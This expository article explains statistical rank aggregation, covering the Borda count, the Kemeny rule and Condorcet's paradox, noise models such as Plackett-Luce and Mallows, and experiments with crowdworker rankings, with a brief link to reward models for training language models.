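# Combining rankings made by people: statistical rank aggregation and the special features of human judgment

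## What it means to combine rankings

Rank aggregation is the task of turning several orderings of the same items into one. A hiring committee does this when it combines its members' rankings of the candidates, and a website does it when it merges the results of several search engines. The subject began with voting theory in eighteenth-century France, and psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have added to it since. Anything that produces a ranking counts as a *judge*, whether it is a person, a search engine or a computer model, and the arithmetic is the same for all of them.

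### Rankings, pairs and distance

A *ranking* puts items in order from first to last. A full ranking covers every item being compared, and a partial ranking covers only some. What a partial ranking implies about the missing items depends on how it was made. A diner who ranks the four dishes she has tasted gives no information about a fifth dish. But when a search engine returns its hundred best pages, a reader can assume that every other page in its index ranks below them. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (2001), call this second kind of partial ranking a top-d list, where d is its length.

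The smallest partial ranking has two items and is usually called a pairwise comparison. A full ranking of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so someone who ranks ten items has in effect made 45 of them. But someone who makes those 45 comparisons one at a time may put A above B, B above C and C above A, and no ranking fits all three comparisons. Every ranking is by construction *transitive*, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.

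Pairs also give a natural measure of how far apart two rankings are. The *Kendall tau distance* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. For example, A B C and B C A order A and B differently, and A and C differently, but both place B before C, so the distance is 2. Identical rankings are at distance 0, and a ranking and its reverse are at the maximum, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n items. The distance also equals the fewest swaps of neighbouring items needed to change one ranking into the other. For a partial ranking, Dwork and colleagues count only the pairs that it contains.

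### Five judges and three rules

Suppose five judges rank three items. Three of them say A B C, and the other two say B C A.

The simplest rule is *plurality*, which counts first places and ignores the rest of each list. A has three, B has two and C has none, so A wins.

The *Borda count* uses the whole list. An item earns one point from each judge for every item that judge ranks below it. With three items, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. A gets two points from each of three judges, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of those three judges and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. C gets 2, so the Borda order is B A C.

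The *Kemeny rule* picks the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the rankings that the judges gave. With three items there are only six orders to try:

| Possible order | Distance to A B C (three judges) | Distance to B C A (two judges) | Total over five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B A C | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B C A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A C B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C A B | 2 | 2 | 10 |
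| C B A | 3 | 1 | 11 |

The ranking A B C wins, so A is first again. Three of the five judges put A over B, three put A over C, and all five put B over C, so this ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. An item that beats every other item by majority is a *Condorcet winner*. If there is one, the Kemeny rule always puts it first.

The Borda count gives a different result because an item's score is the number of pairwise contests it wins, added up over all the judges, as Young (1994) points out in *Optimal Group Decisions*. A wins three contests against B and three against C, for 6 points. B wins only two against A but all five against C, so it finishes ahead with 7. Removing C from every list leaves A with 3 points and B with 2, which reverses their order even though no judge has changed their mind about either.

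The mathematician Marquis de Condorcet made this complaint in the 1780s and thought it fatal to the Borda count. His example had 81 voters and three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and beats Jack easily, yet Paul wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. Condorcet wrote that the method is bound to go wrong as long as "it relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments", meaning how Peter and Paul each fare against Jack. Young gives a more extreme example, with a hundred voters, three serious options (a, b and c) and three weak ones that a strategist has added to the ballot. The Borda order of the serious options is b a c without the weak ones and c a b, the exact reverse, with them. The Kemeny order of the three is a b c in both cases.

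The Borda count still has serious defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the best argument for it, which comes from the mathematician Donald Saari. Condorcet's 81 voters include thirty who split evenly among the rankings Peter–Paul–Jack, Paul–Jack–Peter and Jack–Peter–Paul. Each candidate is first, second and last equally often in that group, so Saari argues that its votes should cancel out. A smaller group of three cancels in the same way. Of the 48 voters who remain, 28 prefer Paul to Peter and 20 prefer Peter to Paul. On this view, Peter's one-vote majority over Paul comes entirely from voters whose opinions amount to a tie. The dispute is still open, and further arithmetic seems unlikely to settle it.

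A practical drawback of the Kemeny rule is that the Kemeny order is hard to compute when there are many items. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the number grows rapidly as items are added. Young's view in 1994 that modern computers had made the issue "largely moot" holds for elections with a handful of candidates. For longer lists, Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with only four rankings to combine, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable on every long list. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, still describe a severe bottleneck in practice. People therefore use approximations. One that Dwork and colleagues offer for full rankings measures how many places each item moves instead of counting reversed pairs. The best order by that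 measure is quick to find, and its total Kendall tau distance is at most twice the minimum.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

In the five-judge example the majorities at least formed an order. They don't have to. Suppose three judges rank three answers from a chatbot, y1, y2 and y3:

- one says y3 y1 y2
- one says y2 y3 y1
- one says y1 y2 y3

Of three judges, two rank y1 over y2, two rank y2 over y3, and two rank y3 over y1, so the majority preference runs in a circle. Each judge's own ranking is transitive, and the inconsistency appears only in the pooled votes. None of the three rules produces a single winner. Each answer has one first place and three Borda points, and the Kemeny rule gives a three-way tie between the judges' original rankings.

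This is Condorcet's paradox. A method that summarises a group's preferences as one score per item can't represent a cycle, because scores always put the items in order, possibly with ties. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if there are no exact ties, scores for AI outputs can match every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle.

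It is less clear how often cycles occur. If every ranking were equally likely, an election with five candidates and seven voters would produce a majority cycle 21.5 percent of the time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on voting methods. Real voters' rankings are far less random, and the most thorough review of actual elections found that cycles typically had not occurred. The evidence is limited, however, because ballots rarely record how voters compare every pair of candidates.

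The majorities in a cycle usually differ in size, and then the Kemeny rule gives an answer. In an example of Condorcet's that Young works through, 33 of sixty voters prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c, and 35 prefer c to a. Any order must overrule at least one of these majorities. The Kemeny rule overrules the weakest, the 33 to 27 for a over b, and the result is b c a. That seems sensible, but if c is removed, a goes back above b, so the Kemeny rule too can let a third item decide the order of two others.

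Some defect of this sort is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more items, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one ordering while also respecting unanimous preferences, letting no single judge dictate the result, and ordering each pair only by how the judges rank that pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the theorem in detail.

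The Borda count and the Kemeny rule both violate the condition about pairs, but the Kemeny rule preserves more of it. Any run of neighbouring items in a Kemeny order keeps its order when all the other items are deleted. Weak items at the bottom therefore can't change the order at the top, so the strategist's trick fails. Young shows that no other rule has this property and also meets a short list of standard fairness conditions.

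### A fair compromise or a true order

Young distinguishes two purposes for a combined ranking. If people disagree because they want different things, the aim is a fair compromise between them. If they disagree because some of them are mistaken about a matter of fact, the aim is the best estimate of a *true order*, one that is correct whatever the judges think. There is a true order for cities ranked by population, for example, but not for flavours of ice cream. Many cases fall in between. Young's example is a vote on which of three policies would cut crime most per dollar, a question with a right answer that nobody can look up.

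Suppose the five judges are choosing a dish to share. The Kemeny rule picks A, although two of the five like it least. B is nobody's last choice and could easily be called the better compromise. The Kemeny rule always returns a ranking that more than half the judges submit, however strongly the rest object. Squaring the distances before adding them gives more weight to badly served judges, and would also produce the ranking B A C. Young objects that this gives too much weight to judges with extreme views. Whether this extra weight is a flaw or the purpose of a compromise depends on what one means by fair.

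Suppose the five judges are ranking three cities by population. The goal is now to find the order that best explains their rankings, and a minority has no claim to a share of the answer. Condorcet assumed that each judge gets each pair right with the same probability p, greater than 1/2, independently of the other judges and the other pairs. The five judges have made fifteen pairwise judgments. If the true order is A B C, four of them were wrong, and if it is B A C, five were. The last column of the table above gives this count of errors. The order that needs the fewest errors is the most probable, so the Kemeny order is also the best estimate of the true order.

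This coincidence is the main reason for the Kemeny rule's standing. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) restates it in modern terms, saying that the order closest to the given rankings is also the maximum-likelihood estimate under the Mallows model. This is a noise model, meaning that it specifies how likely each ranking is, and it grew out of Condorcet's assumption. But one justification can fail while the other holds. Suppose the three judges who answered A B C had all copied from the same out-of-date atlas. Their answers would then amount to one opinion, and A B C might no longer be the best estimate of the true order. It would still be the order closest to the five rankings, so if the question had been one of taste, the case for it as a compromise would be unchanged.

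The aims can also diverge in a subtler way, because the most probable order need not begin with the item most likely to be best. Young (1988) noted in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet had overlooked this, and that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best item. In the example of the five judges, suppose all six orders are equally likely beforehand and p is 0.55, so that the judges are only slightly better than chance. A B C is the single most probable order. But the two orders that put B first require five and six errors, while the other order that puts A first requires nine. Adding up the probabilities gives B a 44 percent chance of being the largest city and A a 40 percent chance. Once p rises above about 0.59, A becomes more likely than B. So a rule that looks unfair as a vote, because it overrides a majority, can be the right way to pick a winner from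 unreliable judgments.

### From the Paris Academy to AI training

Jean-Charles de Borda presented his method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and it appeared in print in 1784. Condorcet's treatise followed in 1785. The two men belonged to rival factions of the Academy, and according to Young, Condorcet referred in print only to the method of "a famous mathematician". Condorcet worked out how to find the most probable order of three items, but not of four or more. John Kemeny proposed his distance rule in 1959 as a way of averaging opinions. In the 1980s, Young identified Kemeny's rule as the general solution Condorcet had been looking for.

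A separate line of work began in psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgement", in which each item has an underlying value that a person perceives with some random error. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces the models now in use to this research on how people tell stimuli apart, and to later studies of how they choose a means of transport. Voting theorists had mostly studied which rule is fair, while psychologists wanted to know how a person forms a judgement and why the same person might answer differently on another day.

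Around 2001, search engines became a new kind of judge in rank aggregation. Dwork and colleagues counted at least 24 general-purpose search engines that February, and they wanted to merge the results so that a page ranked too high by a few engines because of spam would still rank at the bottom of the combined list. Unlike an election, which has many voters and few candidates, this problem had few judges and an enormous number of items, nearly all of them missing from any given list.

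People became the judges again around 2010 with crowdsourcing, when researchers began paying strangers on the internet small sums to compare things. Those who ran such projects often combined the answers by voting, without thinking much about which voting rule to use. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) tested several rules on real human votes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Developers have since used the same kind of data to train language models. An *annotator*, a person who compares AI outputs to produce training data, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and train the language model towards higher scores. Zeng and colleagues describe the usual formula for turning scores into choices, the Bradley-Terry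 model, which is directly related to Thurstone's.

The same methods have been used to combine sports results, search engine results, votes and the judgments of paid annotators. Neither the Borda count nor the Kemeny rule depends on where a ranking came from, and for a long time few people asked whether it should. Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* that rankings made by people "may be substantially different from traditional statistical ranking data", because people differ in what they prefer and also misjudge what they see. If that is right, rankings made by people may need their own models. A model that fits other ranking data well could misdescribe human judges, and an aggregation rule justified by that model would then lose part of its justification.

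## The standard statistical models of rankings

Statisticians usually fit one of two kinds of noise model to rankings. In a *random utility model*, every item has a score, and each judge perceives the scores with some random error and ranks the items by the perceived scores. The *Mallows model* has a central order instead of scores, and a ranking is less likely the further it is from that order. The two models can put different items first when fitted to the same rankings.

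### From noisy scores to whole rankings

Thurstone's model of 1927 is the oldest random utility model. Call item A's score s(A). A judge perceives s(A) plus a random amount, and s(B) plus another random amount, and puts A above B if A's total is larger. In the simplest version, Case V, the random amounts are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread for every item. If the standard deviation is 1, then

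P(A above B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, a gap of one unit gives 0.76, and a gap of two gives 0.92. Only the gaps matter. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, and neither does a judge's generous mood if it lifts every item by the same amount.

The *Bradley-Terry model* has the same structure but uses the logistic curve, which is almost the same shape:

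P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

The formula is easier to work with in terms of weights. If w(A) = exp(s(A)), it becomes w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), so an item of weight 3 beats an item of weight 1 three times out of four. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Thurstone's model gives 0.81 for the same chain, and a gap this small is hard to detect. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, mentions a large body of pair-comparison data that both models fitted very well, as did a third model based on quite different psychology.

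The *Plackett-Luce model* extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. The judge picks the top item with chances proportional to the weights, then picks the next item from those that remain, and so on down the list:

P(A B C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C))

Suppose the weights are 5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. A comes first with probability 5/10. If A is first, B comes second with probability 3/5, so the ranking A B C has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The ranking B C A has probability 3/10 × 2/7, or about 0.09. Three of the six rankings put A above B, and their probabilities add up to 0.625, or 5/8, which is the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives for A and B alone.

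Partial rankings are easy to include, but the denominators depend on whether the judge considered the missing items. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two cases. If a diner has tasted only A and B, the chance of putting A first is 5/8. If a search engine considers all three and returns only A as the best, the chance is 5/10, because A also had to beat C.

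### Why Gumbel noise gives the Plackett-Luce model

Picking items one at a time gives the same ranking probabilities as sorting noisy scores if the noise follows a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that a standard Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

One way to see why is to imagine that each item has an alarm clock that rings at random, at a constant rate equal to the item's weight. The chance that A's clock rings first is w(A) divided by the sum of the weights. How much longer the remaining clocks take to ring doesn't depend on the time already elapsed, so the next ring is again a pick in proportion to weight, and the order of the rings is a Plackett-Luce ranking. The negative logarithm of each waiting time is the logarithm of the item's weight plus Gumbel noise. This is a noisy score, and the earlier an item's clock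 rings, the higher its score.

Eric Holman and Anthony Marley had already found this link, and Yellott showed when other noise distributions give the same probabilities. For pairs alone, several distributions give exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Once judges also choose among three items, only Gumbel noise gives the Plackett-Luce probabilities, provided that the noise is independent and identically distributed across items. So data on pairs alone can't show whether people rank longer lists as the Plackett-Luce model predicts.

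Yellott also gives a reason to use Gumbel noise. Suppose a guest can choose a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and a waiter replaces these with ten identical servings of each. The chance that the guest chooses coffee should presumably stay the same. Among models of Thurstone's type, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees this.

### Fitting the scores

The usual way to estimate the scores is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the scores that make the observed rankings most probable. In the Bradley-Terry model, these are the scores at which every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A computer can find them by starting with equal scores, raising the score of any item that has won more than expected, lowering the score of any that has won less, and repeating until the numbers match. If every pair has met equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the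 items by their number of wins, which gives the same order as Borda.

A Plackett-Luce fit can disagree with the majority. In the voting example, three judges rank the items A B C and two rank them B C A, so the majority prefers A to B. The likelihood is the cube of the probability of A B C times the square of the probability of B C A. It is highest when B has about 53 percent of the total weight, A 32 percent and C 15 percent. B comes first, as it does in the Borda count, because all five judges rank B above C while only three rank A above C. These comparisons with C affect the order of A and B because each item has a single score for all its comparisons.

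Fitting is fast; Turner and colleagues' software took 1.4 seconds to fit 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. But it can fail when an item never beats another, because the likelihood then keeps rising as that item's score falls towards minus infinity. Without ties, estimates are finite only if a chain of wins links any two items in each direction. In the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, four drivers came last in every race they entered, and an earlier analysis left them out. Turner and colleagues keep them by giving every driver half a win and half a loss against an imaginary opponent, which keeps the scores finite and pulls them slightly closer together.

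### The Mallows model

The Mallows model starts from Condorcet's assumption that a judge gets each pair right independently with probability p, where "right" now means in agreement with the central order. If the answers contain a cycle, the judge throws them all away and starts again. What survives is a ranking, and its probability is

P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

where d is the Kendall tau distance from the central order, φ = (1 − p)/p, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For n items, Z is the product (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)…(1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹). A φ of 0 always produces the central order, and a φ of 1 makes every ranking equally likely.

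For three items with central order A B C and p = 2/3, φ is 1/2 and Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 21/8.

| Ranking | Distance from A B C | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0 | 8/21 |
| B A C | 1 | 4/21 |
| A C B | 1 | 4/21 |
| B C A | 2 | 2/21 |
| C A B | 2 | 2/21 |
| C B A | 3 | 1/21 |

Neighbours in the central order are ranked correctly with probability p. For A and B, the relevant rows add up to 14/21, or 2/3. For A and C they add up to 16/21, or 0.762, although the judge was no better at comparing A with C than at comparing neighbours. The increase comes from discarding cycles. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs only one error, the one about A and C. The opposite cycle needs two errors and has A and C the right way round. Discarding cycles therefore removes more wrong answers about A and C than right ones.

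### Why the Kemeny order is the most likely one

Young's 1988 result follows from the formula. If the judges are independent, the probability of all their rankings is the product of the separate probabilities. The exponents add, so the product is φ raised to the total distance, divided by Z once for each judge. Z doesn't depend on the central order, and φ is less than 1, so the product is largest for the order with the smallest total distance, which is by definition the Kemeny order. Finding this order doesn't require knowing p, as long as p is above 1/2 and the same for every judge.

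The item most likely to be best, by contrast, does depend on p. If all orders are equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is best is proportional to the sum of φ^D over every order that begins with A, where D is that order's total distance to the judges' rankings. When the judges are accurate, φ is small and the order with the smallest D contributes most of the total, so the item most likely to be best is the first item of the Kemeny order. When they are close to guessing, φ is just below 1 and φ^D falls almost in a straight line as D grows, so the item most likely to be best is the one whose orders have the smallest sum of distances. For the five judges, the distances add up to 11 for the two orders that begin with B and 13 for the two that begin with A, so B overtakes A when p is low.

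In general, that sum differs between items only through the number of times a judge ranked something above the item. The item with the smallest sum therefore has the most Borda points, so the Borda count finds the most likely winner when noise is very high. Young reached this conclusion from an example. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, consider his analysis flawed, apparently because it allowed a judge's answers to form cycles although it was meant to be about rankings. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, established the result rigorously and extended it to choosing several items.

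How much noise counts as "very high" depends on the number of judges. With five judges, the switch from B to A comes at a p of about 0.59. With fifty judges divided in the same proportions, it comes at about 0.51. The high-noise argument for the Borda count is therefore strongest for small panels of poor judges, and weak for a large crowd with even modest skill.

The Kemeny order is hard to compute because of majority cycles. Without cycles, the majorities form an order, and sorting the items by majority finds it. With cycles, any order must overrule some majorities, and the best way to break one cycle may be a poor way to break another that shares some of its pairs, so the cycles can't be handled separately. Procaccia and colleagues proved that finding only the item most likely to be best is also NP-hard. But if many judges follow one Mallows model, nearly every majority agrees with the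 central order and few cycles arise. Hard cases tend to have few judges, judges who are close to guessing, or judges who don't share a central order.

### What the models assume

All these models, in their standard form, rest on four assumptions, and three of them limit what the pairwise probabilities can be.

| Assumption | Restriction on pairwise probabilities |
|---|---|
| One central order, or one set of scores, for all judges | Majority preferences can't form a cycle |
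| Equal noise for every item | Random utility models: the probability depends only on the gap in scores. Mallows: it depends only on the number of places between the items |
| No influence of the other items | The probability for a pair is the same on every list (only partly true of Mallows) |
| Independent judges | None |

**One central order.** In *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2019) write that a basic assumption of most aggregation models, that all judges share one true ranking and are equally accurate, rarely holds. When judges don't share one ranking, their pooled preferences can form a cycle. For example, if three equal groups of judges have the central orders A B C, B C A and C A B, and each group follows a Mallows model with p = 2/3, then in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 52 percent of the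 judges. No single Mallows or Plackett-Luce model can produce those percentages.

Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model assume equal noise for every item, so the probabilities for A against B and B against C fix the probability for A against C. If A is favoured over B and B over C, then A must be favoured over C by more than A is over B or B is over C. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a class of cases where this fails and only a weaker rule holds, roughly that A's advantage over C is at least as large as the smaller of the other two. The normal random utility model removes the stronger restriction by letting the noise differ from item to item.

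The Mallows model is stricter still. Ten items form 45 pairs, but the model allows only nine different probabilities, one for each possible number of places between two items, and p determines all nine. Mao and colleagues point out that the model can't represent judges who are sure about the top and bottom of a list and unsure about the middle.

Part of this rigidity comes from the Kendall tau distance. In *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025) learn the distance from the data instead. They raise the number of places each item has moved to a power α and add up the results. Swapping the first and last of four items then adds 3^α times as much to the distance as swapping two neighbours, so a large α makes long jumps rare.

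Their method first finds the central order with α set to 1, which a fast matching algorithm can do. They prove that, given enough rankings from the model, this recovers the right order whatever the true α is. With the order fixed, they search for the α and the noise level that maximise the likelihood. Computing Z is the difficult part because it no longer has a simple formula, so they approximate it by ignoring rankings in which any item moves very far. They were motivated partly by the fact that a swap at the top of a page of search results matters more than a swap of the 91st and 92nd results, but the new distance doesn't reflect this, because swapping neighbours adds the same amount to the distance anywhere on the list.

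In any random utility model with fixed scores and noise, adding item C to a list doesn't affect the order of A and B, which depends only on their own scores plus noise. In the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of choosing A rather than B first are also the same on every list that contains both, a property called Luce's choice axiom.

The Mallows model only partly meets the assumption. Items above or below both A and C in the central order don't affect the probability that A beats C, but an item between them does. In the example above, A beats C with probability 0.762 when B is on the list. A Mallows model for A and C alone, with the same p, gives 0.667.

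In *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) warn experimenters that the same p also produces a smaller share of reversed pairs on a longer list. By their formula, judges with p = 2/3 reverse about 30 percent of the pairs on a list of three items, 16 percent on a list of ten, and 2 percent on a list of a hundred. They found that real rankings don't follow this pattern, and they recommend fixing the expected share of reversed pairs and calculating φ from it for each list length.

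The assumption that judges are independent affects how much evidence the data are taken to contain, but not the pairwise probabilities. If a hundred judges copy from ten, the expected share who put A above B is the same, but that share is only as reliable as ten opinions. The predicted pairwise frequencies can therefore match the observed ones well even when the analyst is far too confident in the result.

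### Checking the fit

The most direct check of a fitted model compares the pairwise frequencies it predicts with those in the data. Mao and colleagues do this for every pair of items. As a small example, the best Mallows model for the five judges' rankings has central order A B C and p of about 0.70.

| Pair | Observed | Plackett-Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
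| B above C | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| A above C | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Neither model can match the observed column, in which A is favoured over B but has a smaller advantage over C than B does. Equal noise rules out that combination. With only five judges, the mismatch could easily be chance. The Mallows model makes the five rankings about 17 percent more probable than the Plackett-Luce model does. This difference is far too small to choose between the models, even though one puts A first and the other puts B first.

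With more data, an analyst can fit each model to some of the rankings and calculate how probable it makes the rest. This *held-out likelihood* penalises a model whose extra parameters have only captured chance patterns in the sample. Alimohammadi and Asgari compare models by how well they predict held-out rankings. They hold back the last sixth of their sports rankings, so that later weeks can't inform predictions about earlier ones, and split people's rankings of sushi at random.

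Held-out likelihood shows which of two models is better, but both may be poor. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data could plausibly have come from a given model. Mollica and Tardella (2020), in *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models*, review the options and remark that people who work with rankings very often skip this step. With four items or fewer, an analyst can count how often each ranking occurs and compare the counts with the model's predictions in a chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences after dividing each by its expected count. Five items have 120 rankings, many of which may never occur in the data, so analysts usually count something coarser, such as first places, pairwise wins, or distances from the most likely order. To judge whether a discrepancy is too large to be due to chance, the analyst can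 simulate many data sets from the fitted model and see how often they produce one at least as large.

Each test can detect only some kinds of failure. Pairwise counts can't distinguish noise distributions that differ only when judges choose among three or more items. Mollica and Tardella therefore propose a test that checks whether the odds between two items stay the same from the first pick to the last. Their second test uses how often each item comes first and last. In simulations with 300 to 600 rankings, it rarely rejected an extended Plackett-Luce model even when the data came from a Mallows or Thurstone model, so passing it is little evidence that the model is right.

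## Whether the rules that are best in theory win on human votes

A noise model can fit a set of rankings imperfectly and still lead to a good rule for combining them. A more practical way to test the rules is to ask people a question with a known answer, combine their rankings by several rules, and count each rule's mistakes. Mao and colleagues did this in their Mechanical Turk experiment on voting rules. The Borda count, which does well in theory, was among the worst rules for finding the best item, and plurality did much better than the models predict.

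### What the models predict

Mao and colleagues first simulated votes to see how well each rule should perform if a standard model were true. Each election had ten voters and four items, and they ran 100,000 elections at every noise level. The votes came from either Condorcet's model, with p between 0.55 and 0.67, or Thurstone's, with equal gaps of 0.1 to 0.4 between neighbouring scores.

They compared plurality, Borda, Kemeny, a fitted Thurstone model and *maximin*, which scores each item by the number of voters who support it in its worst pairwise contest. In the five-judge example, A scores three (against B), B scores two (against A) and C scores zero (against B), so the maximin order is A B C.

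Plurality was consistently the worst at finding the best item. Borda was nearly always the best of the simple rules, and under Thurstone's noise it did almost exactly as well as the fitted Thurstone model. Kemeny did slightly better than Borda only in Condorcet's model with p above 0.6. Plurality and maximin both did badly at recovering the whole order, as measured by Kendall tau distance from the truth.

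Even in Condorcet's model, Borda got fewer pairs wrong than Kemeny when noise was high. This is consistent with Young's result, which concerns only the chance of getting the whole order exactly right. When judges are close to guessing, that chance is small for every order, and an order other than Kemeny's can have fewer wrong pairs on average.

### Puzzles and dots

For the human votes, Mao and colleagues needed questions with a true order and a difficulty they could adjust. In one task, workers ranked four sliding puzzles (3×3 boards with eight numbered tiles and one gap) by the number of moves needed to solve them. The four puzzles were always three moves apart, and the closest was 5, 7, 9 or 11 moves from the solution. In the other task, workers sorted four pictures from fewest dots to most. The picture with the fewest dots had 200, too many to count comfortably, and each of the others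 had 3, 5, 7 or 9 more than the one before it.

Each task had four difficulty levels, with 40 sets of items per level and about 20 rankings per set. This gave 3,200 rankings for each task, from about 1,300 workers in all. Workers first passed a short quiz, then earned ten cents per ranking, and never saw the same set twice. The items appeared in random order in a square, so that workers couldn't just accept an order already on the screen.

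All the rules made more mistakes as the tasks got harder. Borda was consistently among the worst at finding the best item, significantly so at several points (at the 0.01 level), while plurality was never the worst. The results for the whole order were closer to the simulations. Plurality and maximin made noticeably more mistakes than the rest, and none of Borda, Kemeny and Thurstone was clearly best.

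Mao and colleagues still recommend Borda for producing a full ranking, because it is simple and did as well as the Thurstone model. For picking a single item, they support plurality, which also saves money because each worker only has to name a favourite.

A rule can do better by ignoring most of each ranking if people's first choices are informative and the rest of their rankings are mostly noise. Suppose each judge puts the best of four items first 40 percent of the time, puts each of the others first 20 percent of the time, and fills the remaining places at random. Borda then needs about 1.5 times as many judges as plurality to separate the best item from a given rival equally reliably, because the random lower places add noise to its totals. In a Mallows model with p = 0.6, by contrast, plurality needs about 1.2 times as many judges as Borda to separate the best item from the runner-up.

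This kind of explanation is plausible for the puzzles. Many people can solve a five-move puzzle in their heads but few can solve a fourteen-move one, so the puzzle closest to its solution may be the easiest to place. The explanation is less convincing for the dots, because all four pictures look about equally full. The experiment didn't test either explanation, though later work fitted more flexible noise patterns to the same data.

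### How strong the evidence is

The experiment used only four items, which favors plurality. In a Mallows model with p = 0.6, the worst of four items comes first on 12 percent of ballots, but the worst of ten comes first on fewer than 1 percent. With ten items, plurality therefore has almost no first-place votes to use in ordering the bottom of the list.

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, studied how many Mallows votes each rule needs to recover the whole order with a given reliability. Kemeny needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, and no rule needs fewer. For Borda, a number that grows roughly with the square of the number of items is enough. For plurality, the number grows exponentially. These results apply only to recovering whole orders. An earlier result they cite, from a different model with one correct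 answer, suggests that plurality is not far from optimal for finding a single winner. Plurality's good performance on human votes is therefore less surprising given theory in general than it is under the two models in the simulation.

The statistics also call for some caution. There were only 40 sets at each difficulty level, so always failing on one more set raises a rule's error rate by 2.5 percentage points. Mao and colleagues simulated ten-voter elections by repeatedly drawing random groups of ten from the roughly twenty people who had ranked each set, then compared the rules on these groups with a paired t-test. But two groups drawn from the same set share five voters on average and rank the same four items. If the test treated every group as a new observation, its p-values are too small, and the paper describes no correction for this. The more persuasive evidence is that Borda did poorly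 at finding the winner in both tasks and across difficulty levels.

The workers also differed enormously in effort, at least on the puzzles. Most compared the puzzles in their heads, some used pencil and paper, at least one built a physical puzzle and slid the pieces around, and a few wrote code to find the exact number of moves. The simulations assumed that all voters were equally accurate, so the puzzle results might only show that this assumption was wrong. A method that weighted judges by skill might have restored the expected order of the rules.

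The results of the dots task are harder to reconcile with the theory. Effort made little difference there, and workers often commented that they couldn't think of a better method than looking. These voters should have been about as equal in skill as human voters get, yet Borda still did badly.

They were not necessarily independent, though. Everyone who ranked a given set saw the same four pictures, so they could all have underestimated the number of dots in a picture that happened to look sparse. Shared errors would make every rule less accurate, and it isn't obvious why they should affect Borda the most.

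### Rules that don't depend on one noise model

One response is to look for rules that work under many noise models. Caragiannis and colleagues call a rule *accurate in the limit* if its chance of returning the true order approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. They show that a large class of rules, including Kemeny, has this property under any noise model in which rankings become less likely as their Kendall tau distance from the truth increases, even if the decline isn't exponential as in the Mallows model. The same holds for rules that always rank A above B when A is more often in first place, more often in the top two, and so on down the list. Borda and plurality both belong to this second class, so the guarantee can't explain why one beat the other with ten voters.

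Kendall tau distance might be the wrong measure of how people err. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2014) therefore looked for a rule that would be accurate under every possible distance measure, given infinitely many votes. They prove that, within a very large family that includes all the familiar rules, only the rule that returns the most common complete ranking meets this requirement.

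Their proof uses an example in which the true order is B A C. Four of every nine judges give that order, three say A B C and two say A C B. The majority puts A over B by 5 to 4 and B over C by 7 to 2, so Kemeny returns A B C however many people vote, even though the most common ranking is the right one. But the noise in this example is peculiar, because two judges in nine make two swaps to reach A C B and nobody makes the single swap that gives B C A.

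This robustness comes with drawbacks. With many items, every ranking may occur only once, and then the rule gives no guidance. The rule can also lower an item in the combined ranking when a voter moves that item up.

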